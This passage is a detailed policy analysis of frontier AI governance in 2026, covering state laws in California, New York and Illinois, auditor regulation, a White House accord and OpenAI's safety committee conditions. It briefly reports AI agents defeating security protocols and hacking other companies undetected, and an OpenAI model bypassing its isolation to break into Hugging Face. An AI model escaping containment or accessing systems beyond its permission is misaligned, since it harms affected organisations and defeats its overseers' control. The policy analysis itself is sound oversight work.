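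A firm that promises little can therefore comply easily. Suppose one firm's framework requires the chief risk officer to approve every release and the board to hear any disagreement within 48 hours, while another's says that senior leaders "consider risk as part of release decisions". Both frameworks seem to satisfy the clause. If the first firm's board hears a disagreement after three days, the firm has broken the law, even though its governance is still far better than the second firm's. The second framework is so vague that the firm could hardly break it, so a cautious lawyer would recommend that wording.

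Other pressures, including the expectations of staff, customers and investors, work against that advice, but they produced little detail before the law existed. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve voluntary frameworks, the median for governance was 20%. No state could then penalise companies for departing from their frameworks. SB 53 allows such penalties, which gives companies a new reason to be vague. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured the act against ten principles for AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It described the regime as "foundational but limited".

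A developer can also weaken its commitments. The act requires it to publish a justification for a material change within 30 days, apparently counted from the change itself, but no official has to approve the change. A company could drop the requirement for the risk officer's approval, release a model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later. Journalists and competitors would notice, which is some deterrent, but the Attorney General could not sue the company for breaking a commitment it had already dropped.

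The maximum penalty is also small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum for a company of that size is about €15 million. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill. The act doesn't state how to count violations, so a court might multiply the figure if a company broke the same promise with several models.

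The design adapts well to change. A developer that merges two teams can rewrite its framework the same week, and legislators do not have to amend the clause because it specifies so little. The thresholds are more likely to go out of date. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to them every year, but the Legislature has to enact any change.

### One reporting line that the law does prescribe

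SB 53 is much more specific about whistleblowers. A large developer must have a process for certain employees to report anonymously a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The company must update whoever made the report every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any accused in them.

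This is a small example of a prescribed structure. It is easy to inspect because an official can ask for the reports and the dates on which directors received them. But it can be slow, like a committee that meets every quarter, since a warning may take three months to reach a director. The law doesn't stop a company from telling directors sooner.

The process covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a dangerous capability while working on something else may not be covered, and the late amendments removed contractors. Employees who aren't covered can still report breaches under California's general whistleblower law.

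### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. According to the National Law Review's summary of an earlier text, a developer's safety protocol had to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance and state its requirements specifically enough for readers to determine easily whether the company had followed them. The second duty addresses the main defect of SB 53, because a promise to "consider risk" would be too vague to satisfy it.

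Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment aligned the act with California's law. Davis Polk describes both laws as requiring frameworks to give "details about internal governance, including incident response". California's law doesn't require developers to name responsible people, so the amendment may have removed that requirement from New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue.

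New York's and California's laws still differ in two ways that matter for supervision. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) also report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the New York act gives a new state office the power to make rules. Depending on how far its authority extends, the office could respond to vague frameworks without waiting for the legislature.

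Illinois went further than California and New York with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act uses the same template as the other two laws, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists stronger duties on internal whistleblower reports.

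| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance in the framework | How the company approaches "internal governance practices" | Details of internal governance, including incident response | Internal governance, on the same template |
| Named senior people | No duty | In an earlier text; may not have survived amendment | No fixed posts, but auditors assess how the company designates and empowers senior staff |
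| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The dates for Illinois come from Wilson Sonsini (2026) and from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

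In Illinois, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and disclose conflicts of interest, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation.

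An auditor can check "designation" by reading an appointment letter, but "empowerment" is close to an outcome. To assess it, the auditor would need to find out what happened when the responsible person wanted to delay a release or demand another test. The law gives auditors access to all the material reasonably necessary for their work, so they could look at messages and minutes as well as the framework. If the officer has never objected to anything, empowerment would be hard to assess, and a drill might be the only way to do it.

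The first part of the audit report checks the developer against requirements that consist largely of following its own framework, so a vague framework may lead to a clean result. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these barely exist for AI. The committee's analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, which called the current AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They were opposing a bill at the time, but California's legislators had taken a similar view a year earlier.

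Illinois's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the full reports, and developers must publish summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

### Whether trust needs more verification

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes a summer 2025 version of the bill that also required annual third-party audits of each developer's compliance with its own protocol. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have had access to whatever they reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would have received the results. Legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

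Without audits, the Attorney General has to learn of a broken promise in other ways, such as from an employee's report, an incident, or a contradiction between the company's public documents. The reports that accompany new models help because each one commits the company to an account of what it did. But the act itself gives neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a developer or demand its internal records, as the AI Office can in Europe. The two offices must publish annual reports from January 2027, but these will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents and employees' complaints, so readers will not be able to tell from them whether any particular company follows its framework.

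Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 has no systematic verification, and the text of the law supports this objection. A breach is likely to go unnoticed if it harms nobody and no insider reports it, and most governance failures are of this kind until they contribute to a disaster.

Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, defends flexible laws, arguing that technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument is weaker for governance than for technical tests. It also does not address the complaint about verification, because a state could let companies choose their own governance and still have someone check whether they follow it.

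*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, gives the fullest defence of the Californian approach. It argues that because AI evolves so quickly, governments that act early, on limited evidence, may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait for more may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating evidence. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, first set out this combination of trust and verification under the same slogan.

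Singer and colleagues call the law a first step and identify early choices that will shape it for years: which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The choice about detail directly affects governance. If officials accept a framework with one sentence on internal governance, other developers will learn that one sentence is enough, and the law will produce little evidence about what good governance looks like.

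Their account is more persuasive about trust than about verification, because the checks it describes depend on an assessment industry that it says California has yet to strengthen. The report discloses that its contributors have ties to both AI developers and the state. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports. They therefore know the subject unusually well, but they are not disinterested judges of whether developers deserve trust.

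### Auditors and verifiers

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that begin to build the missing industry. They create different kinds of checker.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of auditors by January 2029, and from then on auditors must register before selling covered audits. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. An earlier version had stricter employment rules, barring auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

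SB 813 creates a higher rank of auditor, the independent verification organisation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines this as an auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor security.

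By definition, a covered audit examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, which seem to include the governance practices in an SB 53 framework. A verification organisation, however, qualifies through its skill in judging a model's risks. A regulator that wants both governance and model risks assessed should ask for expertise in each.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The text of SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". For now, the two laws mainly determine who may conduct audits if California later requires them.

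### Regulatory markets and lenient checkers

SB 813 comes from an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call regulatory markets. Government sets the outcomes that developers must achieve, such as a maximum level of risk. It then licenses private regulators, which compete to find good ways of achieving and checking those outcomes. Every developer must hire one licensed regulator of its choice. Government supervises the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that lets its clients miss the outcomes.

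The scheme is an outcome-based requirement in which specialists judge compliance, and is meant to make up for government's lack of expertise. Private regulators can pay salaries that governments can't, and can change their methods without new legislation. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, used much the same reasoning when it supported SB 813, describing a system in which California sets outcomes and accredited experts verify that they are met.

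The first version of SB 813 was closer to the original idea than the enacted law is. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes. The 2025 bill would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and decertify those that fell short. Certification would have been optional, but if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. A later version replaced this scheme with a state commission that would set a minimum standard and an advanced one. The enacted law has neither the presumption nor the commission. Under it, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

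The main objection to regulatory markets is that developers will shop for lenient checkers. A company that can choose its verifier will prefer one that passes it, and verifiers know this. A simple calculation shows when the temptation is strong. Suppose that a verifier has n clients paying equal fees. If it writes a strict report, the client leaves with probability s. If it writes a lenient one, the state finds out with probability p and ends its designation, which costs it all n clients. On fees alone, leniency is the better choice when the expected loss from it is smaller:

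p × n < s, or p < s / n

If half of all strict reports drive the client away, a verifier with five clients gains from leniency whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. For a verifier with one client, the threshold is 50%.

For frontier AI, both sides of the inequality favour leniency. There are only a handful of developers, so a specialised verifier will have few clients and be reluctant to lose one. Disasters are rare, so the state is unlikely to detect leniency from results. The calculation leaves out professional pride, lawsuits and the value of a reputation for rigour, all of which encourage strictness. Verifiers that also work for many ordinary users of AI would have more to lose.

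SB 813 addresses part of the problem. A verifier may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying only for a favorable assessment, but not from hiring a different verifier the next year.

Stronger remedies would stop developers from choosing or paying their own verifiers. A supervisor could assign verifiers to companies and rotate them. In a June 2026 policy proposal quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. The state could also repeat a sample of assessments itself, which would raise p directly, but only if it employed people who could do the work.

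The incentive to shop for a lenient verifier also depends on how much certification is worth. Under the 2025 bill, certification brought protection in court, so developers would have had good reason to seek it, and to seek it from the most lenient verifier. The enacted law removes most of that benefit, so developers have less reason to shop around or to hire any verifier at all.

### The state moves to set the standard

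Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed up their implementation. The order cites recent revelations that AI agents had defeated companies' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It requires the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and moves the work on the auditors' registry up to December 2027.

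The order also included a request for the Government Operations Agency to study several changes to the law. One would place verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits. Another would require independent verification of the frameworks and reports that developers publish, following standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". If verifiers decide which standards are adequate, developers can choose a verifier based on the standards it accepts.

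In recommendations published on 18 November, the agency said that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended that companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

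This would bring California much closer to regulatory markets, in which government sets the standard and private bodies check compliance. It would also fix SB 53's central weakness, because a company could no longer comply by promising little. Developers would have more reason to choose lenient verifiers than under the voluntary scheme, because verification would be compulsory, but a common public standard would limit how lenient a verifier could be without contradicting it.

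It is unclear whether the standards would cover governance. The published recommendations concern testing, reporting, containment and shutdown, and none covers who in a company must own or challenge risk. The shutdown proposal would affect governance indirectly, because companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and these work only if someone has the authority to use them at any hour. A verifier could measure this more directly than most other parts of risk governance, by running an unannounced drill and timing how long the company takes to stop a model after the order is given.

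The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on that legislation after taking office in January 2027.

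## The White House accord of 2026 and proposals for binding law

American federal law sets no governance requirements for frontier developers, but six of them have made a public promise about how they will govern risk. On 29 September 2026, their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures.

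### Four layers of control

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) carry a news agency report that quotes most of the accord's operative text. The accord combines prescribed structure with outcomes by naming bodies that each company must set up or hire and giving each body a result to achieve.

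| Layer | What a company must have | What it must achieve | What it may design itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "Robust" controls during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment; no hacking or unintended access to technical systems | The tests, the danger thresholds and the response when a model crosses one |
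| Internal team | A team with the power to do its job | Controls that operate as intended; problems fixed | The team's size, reporting line and distance from research and product staff |
| External scrutiny | An independent auditor or evaluator | Independent assessments of whether controls operate as intended | The choice of firm, its fee, the scope and frequency of its work, and whether to publish the results |
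| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Oversight of the other layers; problems fixed | The committee's membership, its meetings and its power over releases |

The promise that models will not hack comes closest to an outcome-based requirement, because a supervisor can date and count cases of unauthorised access. Mascellino lists four involving Anthropic's Claude models, as well as incidents at Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. A supervisor could ask how many incidents each company had, how long each went unnoticed and whether the same weakness recurred. The companies promise much less on biological and chemical threats. Their controls must "monitor" what models can do in these areas, and the only other commitment that applies is a general promise to resolve issues promptly.

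The signatories already had several of these practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). One of these practices had failed that summer, when the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face bypassed the company's mechanism for isolating its models from the web.

Under the second layer, companies are to "empower" the internal team, much as auditors in Illinois must assess whether senior staff are empowered. But the layer omits the safeguard attached to the EU code's presumption of compliance, that the executive who monitors risk may not also run research or products, so a signatory could put the team under its head of research. It is also unclear whether the team is meant to be a second or third line of defence. It must check the controls, as internal auditors would, but also ensure that problems are fixed, which auditors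 normally leave to managers so that they don't audit their own fixes. The fourth layer is written as though every company had internal auditors, but no layer requires them.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that such auditors could cover governance risks as well as models and computer systems. The governance risks are in areas such as board oversight, safety committees, release gates and the escalation of warnings. A company could use its own staff, outside auditors or both.

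The third layer has a more serious gap, which California's law shares. An outside auditor must assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If it intends to test each model for two days and does so, the control has operated as intended, even if two days is far too short.

The board committee is a familiar prescribed structure. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from auditors and evaluators, but the accord mentions no others. If an engineer outside those teams finds that a model can do something dangerous, nothing in the four layers obliges the company to pass the warning to the committee or allows the committee to stop the release. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff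 concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. A committee that heard only from control teams and auditors might never have learned of those concerns.

### A promise without a supervisor

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The right-hand column of the table supports his objection.

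The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices as models improve. This could raise safety practices at the weakest company, but it could also produce standards that all six find easy to meet.

The closest thing to a supervisor is the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The accord itself gives the task force no power to demand documents or enter a laboratory.

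Parts of the accord could still become enforceable through state law. If a signatory copied the four layers into the framework it publishes in California and then never convened the board committee, the state's Attorney General could sue. The risk of a lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the accord's promises out of the framework.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord set no dates, but the White House published a timetable after task force officials met the six companies on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

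By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

Companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will apply. Hiring them first may be useful if they comment on the drafts, though an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging the company against it. The standards are also internal, so the six companies could adopt six different minimums.

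Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board committee could review compliance on 31 January without an auditor's report and still meet its own deadline. The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but the December statement describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves.

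These deadlines are easy to verify because each concerns an appointment, a document or a meeting. But a company can just as easily meet them in form only, for example by signing a contract with an audit firm on 30 December and agreeing the scope of the work later.

### What an auditor can attest to without a standard

To give an opinion, an auditor needs criteria to compare the facts against. How much an auditor can say about a signatory in January 2027 depends on which criteria exist by then.

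| Statement | Evidence | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The board committee met. | Minutes and attendance records | The accord |
| A control operated. | Logs, a sample of cases, a repeat of the test | The company's own description of the control |
| Governance is effective. | Real warnings traced to a decision, drills, interviews, releases that someone delayed | A shared definition of effective governance, which does not exist |

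An auditor could safely sign a statement that the committee met, but readers would learn almost nothing about risk from it.

A statement that a control operated is more useful, though how much it proves depends on how often the control runs. If an auditor examines n occasions and finds no failures, and failures are independent, the highest failure rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), by the same reasoning as for years without a disaster. An automatic monitor that screens AI agents' actions may run thousands of times a day, and 3,000 clean cases would put the limit at about 0.1%. A rule that the risk officer must approve every major release may apply only four times a year, and four clean cases would put the limit at about 53%.

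Auditors can therefore be much more confident about technical controls than about decisions by a company's leaders. They also cannot tell from four signatures whether the officer could have refused, and auditors in Illinois will face this difficulty when they assess empowerment.

A careful auditor could not yet sign the third statement without qualification. Once a company has its own minimum standards, an auditor could report that it meets them, and the company could easily present that report in a press release as showing that its governance is effective. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, a scale that sets out what different audits can and cannot conclude. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also calls for audits of the whole organisation, including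 how the company makes decisions about safety, whereas the accord requires auditors to look only at controls, monitoring and detection.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Some of the clearest criticism of the third layer comes from people who could earn money from it. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, discloses in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the firm sells accredited AI assurance. Desai argues that the accord requires independent assessments but does not define who is qualified to conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and outsiders would struggle to tell the audits apart.

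Desai gives two examples of how an audit can mislead. The auditor may have helped to design the controls it examines, or it may agree to a scope that leaves out major risks, and customers then take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods, independent review of the auditor's work and reports that state what the auditor left out. Desai also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence. The accord lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could comply by hiring only a technical evaluator, even if nobody on the evaluator's staff knew how to judge a board committee.

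Patrick Sullivan, who works for the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a related argument about lenient verifiers in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, whom rivals could otherwise undercut with careless work.

Both writers have an obvious interest. Rules on qualifications and accreditation would increase demand for established audit firms and keep out newcomers, including small research groups that may be better at finding dangerous behaviour in models. Even so, the gap that Desai identifies is visible in the accord's wording, so the point does not depend on trusting Desai. The remedies are more open to question because none of them changes who pays the auditor, whereas government or pooled funding would.

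The profession has begun to build standards without waiting for a law. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC, a start-up, and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, that combines an established type of examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. According to Deutscher, AIUC developed its framework with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of Fortune 500 companies, so it is a plausible guide to what business customers want to know about the agents they buy. But few customers are in a position to ask whether a risk officer can stop a training run.

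### The case for letting companies police themselves

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Speed is the best evidence for this view. The signatories went from a promise to a timetable in about nine weeks, and their first deadlines fall within another four weeks. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. An accord is also easier to rewrite than a statute if a structure works badly. Trump gave reporters another reason, saying that the models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. Schuett and colleagues favour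 flexibility for similar reasons, but they also want close monitoring by regulators, which the accord lacks.

Nobody has announced what happens to a company that misses one of the accord's dates, or how the public would find out. Developers that did not sign have promised nothing. The most careful companies still have no assurance that their competitors are being as careful, although getting that assurance was one reason to seek a joint commitment.

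Supporters of self-regulation do not always think it is enough. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust require companies to work with government and others. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

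### From promises to law

The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress copied the four layers into a statute unchanged, it would make the internal team, the auditor and the board committee compulsory without defining what any of them must be able to do. A supervisor could check that all three existed, but little else. Congress is unlikely to act soon. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said technological progress had made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete.

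One of the signatories has proposed a much stricter law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined five main elements of legislation for frontier laboratories. A supervisor would examine something different under each.

| Element of Amodei's plan | What a supervisor could inspect |
|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | The company's analysis and the evidence behind it |
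| Outside testing | How the model itself behaves |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Work as it happens, if the law lets them see it |
| Government power to block risky training | Plans for a training run before it begins |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Dates, and records of which model did which work |

The accord is mostly about bodies within the company, while these elements are mostly about models and training runs. The risk assessment is management-based regulation, and the waiting period is a specific rule that anyone with the right records could check. None of the five elements is a committee, an officer or a reporting line, so a company with a powerless risk officer could pass the outside tests if its model happened to be safe. The only organisational arrangement on the list is the presence of evaluators. They would learn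 about the model by running tests, and about how the company handles warnings if they could also attend release meetings and read internal messages.

The power to block training could affect governance more than any committee would. A company that needs permission for each risky run is much like a licence holder, and the government could refuse permission until the company showed that someone had the authority to stop the run. The law would have to state this condition or give the supervisor discretion to set it. Otherwise, a company could argue that the decision should depend only on the model.

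David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually refers to an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, often in a way that keeps out competitors. The charge has some merit, because outside tests and resident evaluators cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic, and a regulator without expertise may take its idea of good practice from the company that proposed the law. Desai, who wants stricter audits, also warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller firms.

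The concern about competitors has a good answer. A law can exempt small developers from its main duties, as California's does, and the waiting period would mostly burden the leading companies, because only a company with a much stronger model would have to hold it back while others caught up. The worry about borrowed standards is harder to answer, but it applies more strongly to the accord, under which companies write the standards themselves without needing a public body's approval. Publicly funding the supervisor's own experts and publishing the reasons for each decision to allow or block a training run would each reduce the danger.

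Britain has no bill comparable to Amodei's plan. A parliamentary committee called for one in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

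## OpenAI's safety committee and the conditions set by two attorneys general

The White House accord calls for each signatory to have an independent board committee. OpenAI has had one since 2024. In October 2025, the company accepted conditions on how it governs safety, including commitments about the committee, and in return the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose its restructuring. Among the American cases so far, this one most resembles a licence with governance conditions.

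### Why two states could set conditions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case everyone. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Both attorneys general could therefore challenge a plan to turn OpenAI into an ordinary business.

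The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the conditions came about. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, said it would have left a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI instead proposed that the nonprofit control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Jennings announced on 28 October 2025 that Delaware would not object. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded similar terms in a memorandum of understanding dated the day before.

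The two offices had spent about a year studying OpenAI, so they could tailor their conditions to it, which a legislator writing for a whole industry cannot do. But they had the most bargaining power before the deal closed. A licensing authority can tighten its conditions when a licence comes up for renewal, whereas the California memorandum has no renewal date and ends only if both sides agree in writing.

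### What the conditions fix

Most of the safety conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. In the table, "the company" means the public benefit corporation, which builds and sells the models.

| Matter | What the conditions fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. | Its staff and budget |
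| Chair | A director of the nonprofit who is not a director of the company; at first Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University | How long the chair serves and who comes next |
| Other members | Nothing specific | Their number and expertise, and whether executives may join |
| Information | The chair may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives what that board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets on safety and security. | What managers send to the board |
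| Powers | To oversee safety and security in development and deployment, and to require mitigations, up to halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit | When to use them |
| Grounds for decisions | Only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | How the mission applies to a particular model |
| Notice | Advance notice to California of material changes to the committee's authority, and to Delaware of significant changes in corporate governance | How far in advance |

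An official can check the first two rows using a list of directors. The row on grounds for decisions is much harder to check, because directors who wanted to protect revenue could still cite the mission in the minutes.

The power to halt a release applies only at the end of a model's development, but a model can do damage earlier, while the company trains or tests it. The Californian memorandum goes somewhat further by requiring a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which might cover a dangerous training run. However, the right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the memorandum does not describe that practice. Bonta's office receives the contract and any material amendments, so it can judge better than the public how far the right extends.

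The chair's right to information also has a weak point. If an engineer finds that a new model can do something dangerous and a manager doesn't pass it on, the finding won't reach the company's board or the board papers that the chair sees. The committee would have to look for it. The conditions help by giving the nonprofit access to the company's research, models and employees. If the two sides disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

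Under California's strictest notice requirement, OpenAI must give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in control of the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to review these proposals at the nonprofit's expense. The provision on the safety committee's authority sets no minimum notice period and provides no budget for experts.

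The memorandum makes the attorney general a little like a supervisor by requiring regular contact. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum has no equivalent provision for the Safety and Security Committee. The conditions also don't require OpenAI to report how often that committee meets, who joins or leaves it, or which releases it has delayed.

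### The committee's history

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024 as an advisory body that would review the company's safeguards and report to the full board within 90 days. The board directors on it were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, so several members were reviewing processes they ran. Quartz reported that the company had just disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI's existential dangers.

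The committee's membership changed within four months. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June and Kolter in August. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported Altman's departure. The committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI also reported that the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and safety evaluations for its o1 model.

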